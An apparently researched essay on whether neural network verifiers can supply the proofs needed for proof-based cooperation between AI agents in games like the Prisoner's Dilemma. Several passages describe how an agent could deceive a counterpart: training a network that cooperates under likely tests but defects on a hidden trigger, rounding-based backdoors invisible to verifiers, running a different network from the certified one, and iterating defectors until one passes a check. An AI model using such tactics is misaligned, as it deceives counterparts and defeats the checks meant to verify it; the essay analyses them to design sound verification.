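Suppose every token in the most likely chain has probability 0.9. The chain's probability is below 0.001 after 66 tokens and about 10⁻²³ after 500. BEAVER would reach its tolerance long before any chain was complete, and its bounds on P would still be 0 and 1. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search grows too large for long responses.

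Developers can remove the randomness by fixing the seed, as Gross and colleagues did. One run then shows the agent's move, however long it reasons, but only for that exact prompt. To cover a set of prompts, a verifier would have to show that all of them lead to the same token at each step, or else follow every alternative. If the prompts lead to two different tokens at each of 20 steps, there can be about a million chains to follow.

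Checking an agent's answer is necessary even when its reasoning is visible. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning chains from two models and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each chain. Among the chains containing a draft of code that passed the security test, 22% in one model and 49% in the other still had a provably risky final answer. So a counterpart may defect even if its reasoning ends with a decision to cooperate. Anyone can calculate the probability that it will defect once the chain is complete, but the agent may write a different chain the next time it plays.

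## From a verifier's verdict to a proof the counterpart can use

Suppose A's developer runs a verifier on A's network and gets the answer "proved". Before relying on that answer, B needs to know what the verifier proved and which network it checked.

### Wrong verdicts

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for a tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for alpha-beta-CROWN, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. These counts include both reported proofs of false properties and reported violations without a valid counterexample. A false proof is worse for B. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, so most of its errors are probably not false proofs.

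NeuralSAT's errors are harder to classify. It made 86 errors on the benchmark of small sentence classifiers, where the property is true in 418 instances and false in 662. It correctly proved 390 of the 418, so the property was true in at most 28 of the errors. In at least 58, then, the property was false, and the published totals don't show whether NeuralSAT reported a proof or supplied an invalid counterexample.

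Even a correct verdict may not come from a proof. SobolBox, another entry, runs the network on a well-spread sample of inputs and then searches around the most extreme outputs. If the outputs it finds stay within the permitted limits, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of them as correct, including 115 for ACAS Xu, and only two of SobolBox's results as incorrect. Despite this record, SobolBox gives B no proof to check, and someone could design a network to defeat the search.

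Some verdicts remain in doubt. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample. However, a wrong proof is especially hard to expose on this benchmark, because its designers removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample. Marabou also reported a proof for every instance of the benchmark in 2023, and that result later turned out to be unsound. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved only 35 instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127. ACT may still be right about the transformer instances, and its developers compare its computed bounds with sample runs to catch errors.

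*SoundnessBench* gets around this problem with 26 small networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. The researchers trained each network to misclassify up to ten chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. At the planted inputs, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one, because a large margin would guide an attack towards these inputs. In the two networks the researchers examined more closely, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly. An attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start found none of the 206 counterexamples.

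When the researchers ran four verifiers on these networks, three of them "proved" false properties:

| Verifier | Where it reported false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | Two of four networks with average pooling | A wrong assumption in the library auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | The same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Both vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function | Unknown, possibly its use of the optimisation solver Gurobi |

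An average-pooling layer moves a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Its developers have since fixed the bug. None of the verifiers reported a false proof for the other ReLU networks, the kind they handle most often. Still, agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence for B if both rely on the same library.

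The method also shows how A could cheat. A could train a network that cooperates under every test B is likely to run but defects in a situation that only A knows. B would need a proof to rule this out, and the proof would have to come from a verifier without this kind of bug.

### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after almost every step. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits and cannot represent the number 16,777,217. Suppose a neuron has to compute

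16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216,

and the network cooperates if the result is at least 0.5. The exact result is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the exact network cooperates. A machine that adds from left to right rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216, gets 0 and defects. A machine that combines the two large numbers first gets 1 and cooperates.

Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX, the format in which verifiers usually receive networks, does not specify the order of arithmetic operations. Graphics processors divide a sum among many units, and software libraries choose between algorithms depending on the workload. The same network may therefore give slightly different results on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

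This affected the 2025 competition. Wu (2025) explained in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one kind of hardware but not on another. The organisers published results both with and without a small tolerance, and the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions between the two.

A tolerance can make a true property count as false. If the output may not exceed 2 and its true maximum is exactly 2, a tolerance of 0.0001 would let a tool submit an output of 2 as a violation. The 2026 rules therefore require an input that meets the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues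 acknowledge that this reference computation also rounds, so it can't settle borderline cases for every machine.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but someone can exploit them. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which the rounded network violates a property that a verifier has proved for the exact one. They also describe networks that Zombori and others built with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Some of those verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, which makes their bounds correct for the exact network but not for the rounded one that runs.

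One remedy is to require a margin. Adding n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, gives an error of at most about

(n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of their absolute values).

For the three numbers above, this limit is about 4. The exact result is only 0.5 above the threshold, so a verifier that allowed for rounding would return "unknown" instead of "proved". For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is 0.0006, so a small margin is enough for a single sum. The verifier would also have to track these errors through the later layers, as it does with its other bounds.

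Another remedy is to build the network with integer arithmetic. Integer sums are exact and don't depend on the order of addition, as long as they stay within the format's range. Cordeiro and colleagues note that integer networks need different verification methods from those in Marabou or alpha-beta-CROWN. This may be worth the trouble for a game, because a proof that "A's network cooperates" has to be about one definite program, and a network whose result depends on an unspecified order of operations is effectively several programs.

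### Proof certificates

When a verifier reports a proof, B has to trust the verifier or repeat its work unless the verifier also supplies a proof certificate. The certificate is a record of the proof steps that a small, separate program can check.

We can write a certificate for the claim that the output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never reaches 2.2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. A verifier proves this by splitting on the second ReLU. In each case, the certificate lists the numbers by which to multiply the known limits so that they contradict a counterexample:

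| Case | A counterexample needs | Multiply and add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ReLU active | 2x₁ ≥ 2.2 | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | 2x₁ ≤ 2 |
| Second ReLU inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.2 | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |

The checker makes sure that the cases cover every possibility, does the multiplications and additions, and confirms that each result contradicts what a counterexample needs. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

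Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Their checker mainly goes through the tree of cases and computes such sums. It needs no division, which makes rounding less of a problem. If Marabou wrongly closes a case because of a rounding error, the check of that case fails and the user gets a warning.

The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and rounds numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe another one written in Imandra, a language that supports mathematical proofs about programs. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower but more trustworthy.

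These certificates can become extremely large because Marabou also records many intermediate bounds it deduces. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes algorithms that remove unnecessary parts. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) uses a certificate that records much less. It lists only the cases, for example "neuron 4 active and neuron 2 inactive", without multipliers or weights. For each case, the checker reads the weights from the network file, sets up the corresponding optimisation problem and uses Gurobi to confirm that it has no solution. Because the format doesn't depend on how a verifier settled a case, Duong and colleagues could add it to alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

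They tested the method on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. The checker confirmed 93.7% of alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs and 99.4% of NeuralSAT's. Alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs had 230 cases on average and NeuralSAT's had 95, but NeuralSAT's cases were harder to check. On 54 problems that Marabou had solved, the checker took at most 38 seconds per proof, while Marabou's own checker took up to 785 seconds.

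The checker has about 800 lines of code, whereas the leading verifiers have about 20,000. But it leaves the hardest part of the reasoning to Gurobi, a large commercial solver. Duong and colleagues say their correctness argument assumes the solver is correct, and they suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. That may not satisfy B, since Marabou's false proofs may have come from its use of Gurobi.

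*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate for networks too large to verify directly. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that the simplification is sound. The paper describes this work as preliminary.

None of the results in the 2026 competition needed a certificate. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them "a longer term goal".

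### Fitting a certificate into DUPOC's limit

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its counterpart cooperates. A bare list of cases leaves out the reasoning that settles each case, so it is not such a proof. A certificate with multipliers comes closer, but DUPOC's proof system may still require every multiplication and addition to be written as a separate step.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a network with 13,000 weights, the size of one in ACAS Xu. Suppose each case needs 1,000 multipliers of ten characters each, and a full proof uses 100 characters for each weight in each case.

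| Number of cases | Certificate, in characters | Full proof, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 2.3 million | 300 million |
| 37,000 | 370 million | 48 billion |
| 2³⁰, or every combination of 30 ReLUs | 10 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

The first row uses the average for alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs, and the second uses the number of splits Reluplex needed for the property about distant aircraft. If k is a billion, DUPOC could accept the first row's full proof but not the second's, although the second row's certificate would fit easily.

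Raising k helps only a little as the number of splits grows. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a limit a thousand times higher may make room for only ten more ReLUs. Removing 82% of a proof makes it about 5.6 times shorter, which makes room for two more. Isac and colleagues point out that a method for writing reasonably short proofs of all true properties would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in logic and computer science. Most researchers expect no such method exists, so some cooperative networks may have no proof short enough for any practical k.

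A could avoid writing out the arithmetic by proving once that the checker is sound. B's program would then accept any certificate that passes the checker, and k would limit the length of the certificate rather than the full proof. But this changes the proof system. If both agents search for proofs about each other, Löb's argument also requires the new system to have sufficiently short proofs of facts about its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for one system, and someone would have to prove it again for a system that includes the checker.

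Both sides also have to agree on what the network file means. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition, and that its documentation describes the convolution operation, which is central to image networks, in a single sentence. In the average-pooling bug, the library's calculations may have been correct for the layer it assumed, but the network contained a different layer. A proof in a system that B trusts would have the same problem if A made the same mistake when translating the network into that system.

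### The network that is running

Even a perfect certificate covers only the file that was checked. Unless someone makes sure that A runs that file, A could publish a certified network and run another one that defects.

This can also happen without intent to deceive. Developers usually train a network in one format and convert it to ONNX for the verifier, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. The deployed system often runs the original network, or a version that the software has rearranged for speed. Retraining the network also requires a new certificate.

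The network is also only one part of the agent. Other code turns the counterpart's program into numbers and the network's scores into a move. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for such a system into three steps: the network has a certain property, the property carries over to the network combined with the code that translates its inputs and outputs, and the whole program then meets its specification. Current verifiers cover only the first step. If A changed the final line of code so that a high score for cooperating led to defection, the network and its certificate would stay the same.

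B can compare a cryptographic hash of the certified file with that of the file A claims to use. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that A's move came from that file. B could also run A's network afterwards and compare the result with A's move. In a one-shot game, this would reveal any deception too late, and if A's network rounds, a different result might be due to rounding rather than deception.

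B therefore needs some control over the computation. The simplest arrangement is a neutral operator who receives both agents, checks the certificates and runs the certified files. Special hardware could do part of this job by signing a statement of which program it has loaded. In both cases, B has to trust the operator or the hardware maker. The certificate also has to cover the complete agent that runs.

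## How far scaling could close the gap

Even if B trusts the operator and can check A's certificate, the certificate still has to prove the right statement about the right kind of network. What verifiers have certified falls short of what two trained agents would need in size, coverage and content.

| | Certified by late 2026 | Needed for two trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 138 million parameters | Up to a trillion parameters |
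| **Coverage** | Small changes to one input, or wide ranges for small networks | Every program the rules allow |
| **Content** | The network's answer stays the same | The agent cooperates only with counterparts that cooperate with it |

Progress on one part of the gap is weak evidence of progress on the other two, because verifiers have often improved on one part by accepting tighter limits on another. BEAVER works on models with 70 billion parameters, but only for one fixed prompt at a time. TwoSafe covers every value of 561 inputs, but in a network with 500 ReLUs.

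### Progress since 2017

ACAS Xu has the longest record. On property 1, PyRAT in 2026 was more than 3,000 times as fast as Reluplex in 2017, although newer machines account for part of the speedup. Ladner and colleagues note that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Each instance now has a limit of 116 seconds.

The networks grew quickly in size and then stopped growing. VGG-16, whose benchmark dates from 2022, was still the largest network in the contest in 2026. The regular track grew from 12 benchmarks in 2024 to 24 in 2026, so verifiers are now tested on a wider variety of problems.

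The competition's rules partly explain this. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same three types of rented machine and the same six-hour cap as the 2026 rules. Gains since 2024 must come from better software, or from teams that switched to a different machine. The contest therefore measures verifiers well, but it is a poor guide to the largest network anyone could verify. The biggest GPU on offer has 24 GB of memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 GB, so storing the weights would fill more than 80 of these GPUs, and computing bounds would need further memory.

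A benchmark also needs votes from at least half the teams to enter the regular track. Designers shrink their networks to suit the verifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark kept two of its four original models, and the designers of an object-detection benchmark replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. Cost matters too. The regular track's time limits add up to 132 hours per tool, or about 1,700 hours for 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues mention the expense of renting machines as a reason for publishing their evaluation software.

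Current language models are far larger than anything in the contest. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters according to The Next Web. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has. Verifiers have handled an increase of this size before, with a 10,000-fold increase between ACAS Xu in 2017 and VGG-16 in 2022, but with a large loss of coverage. The proofs went from covering a whole range of encounters to covering small changes to one photograph.

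### What more hardware would buy

Memory is the most obvious obstacle to verifying large networks, and using several GPUs provides more of it. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to work with the library behind alpha-beta-CROWN, and tested both on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation for each layer between the GPUs. One test network had a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights, about eight times as many as VGG-16. The peak memory on each GPU fell from 26.8 to 13.5 GB, close to the ideal reduction of one half. This suggests that CROWN can process networks much larger than any in the competition, although the experiment measured memory and did not test whether the bounds could prove anything useful. Using interval bounds also makes the results much looser in deeper networks.

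The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores half of each layer's weights on each GPU and assembles a layer only while the verifier is using it. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU. On wide networks, it reduced the memory in use before the calculation by 80–90%. Splitting the weights in two can account for a saving of only 50%, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to buffers that the sharded version does not allocate. Peak memory, which determines whether a problem fits on the GPU, fell by only 34–39% because every GPU still holds CROWN's own matrices in full. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore expect diminishing returns from adding more GPUs.

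These savings disappear when the verifier starts splitting the problem into cases. Each case needs its own set of adjustable slopes, which soon take up far more memory than the network. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on a single GPU and 1,541 MB on each GPU when two were used. A vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes, rather than the weights, among GPUs.

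Even if somebody does that and memory stops being a problem, the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case. In one of the experiments, the verifier went through ten rounds of splitting with two different batch sizes. It handled 6,236 cases with up to 512 at a time, and 49,888 with up to 4,096 at a time. If every split doubles the number of cases, handling eight times as many allows only three more splits, because 2³ = 8.

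In general, if each additional ReLU multiplies the work by g, computers H times as powerful can handle log H / log g more ReLUs. The table gives rounded results for g = 2, the worst case, and for g = 1.1, where the bounds settle most cases early. The last column applies the same formula to a proof that divides each input's range into 25 intervals, as in the earlier small-box example, so each additional input multiplies the work by 25.

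| Increase in computing power | More ReLUs, if each doubles the work | More ReLUs, if each adds 10% | More inputs, at 25 intervals each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 72 | 2 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 145 | 4 |

A proof about all inputs may have to deal with thousands of unstable ReLUs, and even the last row of the table would cover only a small fraction of them. If each additional ReLU doubles the work, the 3,000-fold speedup on ACAS Xu is enough to handle only 11 or 12 more.

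Tighter bounds help more than better hardware when they reduce g, because the benefit of a smaller g grows with the size of the problem. Not every improvement reduces g. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that Clip-and-Verify can cut both the problem size and the running time by over 50% on one family of control problems. If that were a fixed saving of one half, the verifier could handle one more ReLU in the same time in the worst case.

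More computing power can therefore close much of the gap in size as long as the input set stays small, because the work of bounding a network once grows only moderately with the network's size. It can do very little to close the gap in coverage, and it helps with content only after somebody has written down the statement to be proved.

### Verifiers and proofs written by AI

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is the clearest sign of what AI can do for verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using mostly the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, which a large team had been improving for years. Wehbe and Bak also work on an older verifier, nnenum, which settled 1,378 instances and came eleventh. Part of the gap between their two verifiers is due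 to nnenum running without a GPU and entering about half as many benchmarks.

Vibecheck combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound. Its developers describe only the GPU version of branch and bound as "maybe new". So AI has made it much easier to build a good verifier, but the result has the same strengths and weaknesses as the other leading tools. Easier development could matter most for problems that few people have worked on, such as specifications about two agents, because a small team can now build a specialised verifier for them.

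AI can also look for proofs directly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release.

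The length of the first version and how quickly it was shortened are both encouraging for proof-based cooperation. At 50 characters per line, the first version has about 850 million characters, which would just fit within a DUPOC limit of a billion, and the short version has about 4 million. An AI that can do this could supply proofs that no human would have the patience to write, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program checks the result.

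But the proof became more than 200 times shorter because a much shorter argument existed. If the shortest proof that a network is unexploitable has 10¹⁰⁰ steps, no AI can write it down, however capable it is. Most researchers expect that some true properties of networks have no reasonably short proof. Whether this also holds for the networks people actually train is an empirical question that researchers have studied only on very small networks.

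### Looking for short proofs about trained weights

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard it is to prove things about them. ReluSplitter, a program behind one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs become unstable. The property being verified is still true but harder to prove. A developer could try the reverse, searching for an equivalent network with an easier proof, but this would work only if training has left some regularity on which to base the proof.

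Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network leads to shorter proofs about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. Each model has about 8,300 parameters, and on average they answer 99.92% of possible inputs correctly.

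The models use a simple method. Attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the largest number usually dominates the average. Each model then copies the number that received the most attention.

A proof in this work consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and an argument that the bound never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes on a particular model.

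The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The output for a sequence of four different numbers is, in effect, a blend of the outputs for sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. If the model gets all these simpler sequences right, it also gets the blend right, so the program only has to check combinations of three numbers.

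Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which can make the bound very loose. Suppose we need the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y and y ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the part of g that depends on y into f before minimising.

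| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without moving terms | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with two parts of the model simplified | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on the errors | 2²² (4 million) | 0.0003% |

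The second proof in the table takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. If the models read 20 numbers instead of 4, checking all inputs would take about 10²⁹ times as many operations, while the proof with combinations of three would take about 25 times as many. This is the most promising result so far for coverage, because an insight about the network reduced an exponential number of cases to a manageable number, which a thousand times more computing power could not have done.

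The rest of the table is less encouraging. Every further simplification of the model leaves a small error, and a proof has to cover the worst way these errors could combine. If 1,000 independent errors are each 0.01 in size with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't use any information about their signs has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified three matrices separately and multiplied the worst-case errors, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. This could be a much bigger problem in a network with a hundred layers than in a model with one.

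Proofs of average accuracy also fall short for a game, because requirement 2 allows no exceptions. A proof of 95.31% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a counterpart can choose any of them. Even perfect proofs would not solve this, because the average model is actually wrong on about 13,000 inputs. If the inputs were counterparts and the errors were misplaced cooperation, some counterparts could exploit the model, and the developer would need a better network before anyone could look for a proof that nobody can.

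Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same kind of network into proofs. Its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did, which is evidence that those had missed something. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Researchers had already explained most of such a network, but not its ReLU layer. The paper explained that layer as approximating an integral and backed the explanation with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, since a vague or false explanation will not yield a tight bound.

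Verification and interpretability also began to merge in 2026. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers to find a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour, and guarantees that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In principle, a developer could then verify the circuit instead of the whole network within that region. But finding the circuit already requires a verifier that can handle the whole network there.

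The strongest evidence for pessimism comes from even smaller models. In January 2026, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has studied three that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For each one, it also wrote weights by hand that do the task better.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-written one | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
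|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more neurons | No |

For the network with 10 parameters, ARC determined where the output is linear and calculated from the weights that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. This approach doesn't carry over to deep networks, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. In the network with 432 parameters, ARC could explain 5 of the 16 neurons fairly well. Most of the others have too many strong connections for the same kind of analysis. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

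AlgZoo sets a higher standard than verification. ARC wants an explanation of why the network is as accurate as it is, while alpha-beta-CROWN can prove local robustness for networks with millions of parameters without such an explanation. These results suggest that short proofs about all inputs, which depend on such explanations, will be hard to find for large networks, but they don't rule out proving other things about a network with 432 parameters.

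Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, and ARC pursues a similar idea. This may well work for predicting average performance or estimating the probability of rare failures, but it is less useful against a counterpart that searches for cases that depart from the typical.

### Verifying code instead of networks

Some researchers think we should avoid proofs about large networks altogether. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that powerful AI should write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Finding the proof may take superhuman intelligence, but checking it doesn't, so people could use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it.

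In a more recent talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that we should stop assuming we have to deploy neural networks. If Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, worked out a new algorithm for flying to a space station, we would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark thinks we should treat neural networks the same way. His collaborators are working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

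This proposal avoids much of the difficulty with trained weights. ARC could not fully explain its 432-parameter network, but it could write a more accurate one by hand, so a user who only wants the second-largest number doesn't need the trained network. The proposal works even better in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where size and coverage are not obstacles for DUPOC because it is a few lines of code instead of a network.

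The proposal is less convincing for tasks such as reading a contract or recognising an aircraft in a photograph, which people solve with networks because nobody knows how to write the program. An AI might eventually write readable code for them, but that code could be as long and irregular as the network. These tasks also lack the precise definition of success that a proof requires.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general programme that does not require replacing networks. Its three components are a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model may include uncertainty, so the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

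In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification can produce strong guarantees about the real world. A proof is about symbols, and the physical world only approximately follows any model we can write down. Dickson thinks useful models of the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, are far too complex to build soon and would require measurements that are too difficult to collect. He also did not expect advances in AI to help much in time.

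Defenders of the programme can accept much of this, because Dalrymple and colleagues promise safety only relative to the model. An engineer who designs a bridge also relies on an imperfect model and adds a safety margin. Dickson's doubt that AI will help much with finding proofs is also hard to maintain since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But his main objection concerns the model and the specification, and a proof in pure mathematics needs no model of the physical world.

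The weight of Dickson's objection depends on the game. If two programs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma on a trusted computer, the relevant world consists of the two program files, the rules, and a payoff table, so a model of it can be exact. If two aircraft have to avoid each other, the model also has to describe wind, sensors, and pilots, and the objection applies in full. Negotiations between companies' AI agents fall in between. The agents' messages and programs can be represented exactly, but an agreement to deliver goods refers to events that no verifier can observe.

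### Statements about another agent

Larger computers and better proofs cannot establish the two-way property, because Contrarian makes it false for an agent of any size. The achievable goal is an agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with a stated class of counterparts.

Verifiers have only begun to handle statements of this kind. In the 2026 competition, 100 of the 3,618 instances across both tracks came from the two benchmarks that compare runs of ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT's developers extended their zonotopes to specifications with several networks, and alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck also entered both benchmarks. So this part of the gap exists partly because it has received little attention, and cheap AI labour could change that quickly.

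Covering many possible counterparts is harder. The latest version of the verifier NNV can analyse perturbations of a network's weights, which is a step towards proofs about a set of networks instead of a single one. But the proof then has a larger space to cover. If B's network has 13,000 weights and we divide the range of each weight into 25 intervals, there are about 10¹⁸¹⁷³ boxes to check. A proof that covers small changes to one known counterpart would allow for rounding or a little extra training, but not for a different counterpart.

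DUPOC covers every counterpart without examining this space, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. This property comes from DUPOC's design, not from scaling up a verifier. If a network learned a similar structure, or developers built one in, the proof of requirement 2 might be short even for a very large agent. No published result comes close to showing this for a trained network.

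AI could also help developers write specifications. For example, it could propose an equal split in the bargaining game and prove that both networks comply, though A's developer would still have to accept the proposal.

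## Agreements that need less than a proof about the network

People and companies often reach agreements without proving anything about one another, so one could object that the gap between what verifiers can prove and what program equilibrium needs hardly matters. Daniel Filan suggests something similar in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with Oesterheld, who works on alternatives to proof-based cooperation. Filan reads the proofs as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are exactly proofs. Oesterheld agrees, and wonders which programs one can prove things about in practice. The payoffs determine how good such beliefs would have to be.

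### How much certainty is enough

Suppose A's agent cooperates and B's agent betrays it with probability b. If the alternative is mutual defection, cooperating is better for A when

(1 − b)R + bS > P, that is, when b < (R − P)/(R − S).

With the usual payoffs the limit is 2/3, so A could accept a counterpart that is more likely to defect than to cooperate. If A's payoff from being betrayed were S = −1000, the limit would fall to 2/1003, or about 0.2%. In the earlier example of BEAVER's bounds, a language model cooperated with a probability of at least 0.63, so its probability of defecting was at most 0.37, which is within the first limit but far too high to guarantee the second.

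A also wants B to have no reason to defect. Suppose A checks B's agent before the game, catches a defector with probability c, and then defects too. Defecting doesn't pay for B when

(1 − c)T + cP ≤ R, that is, when c ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, A has to catch at least half of all defectors. If T were 21 instead of 5, A would have to catch 90%. False alarms raise the requirement, because they make honesty less rewarding. If A wrongly rejects 10% of cooperators, who then get 0, A has to catch 57.5% of defectors.

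Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose B's agent defects at random with a small probability q, and the random draw in A's check is separate from the one that decides the game. B gains T − R = 2 in a fraction q of games and loses R − S = 3 in a fraction cq of them, so c has to be at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

These calculations assume that both players care only about their average payoff. The limit on b also assumes that the players would otherwise both defect. If B's move doesn't depend on A's, A does better by defecting, whatever b is.

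The assumption most likely to fail is that b and c still hold for a counterpart built to pass the check. Suppose a check passes every cooperator and catches 99 of every 100 defectors. If half of all counterparts are defectors, only about 1% of those that pass will defect. But if players can run the check before they submit, anyone who wants to defect can write variants until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts. Every defector then passes, and half of the counterparts that pass will defect. That is still below 2/3, but the check no longer deters anyone, so the remaining players gain by defecting too and b rises to 1.

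### Committing to a short program

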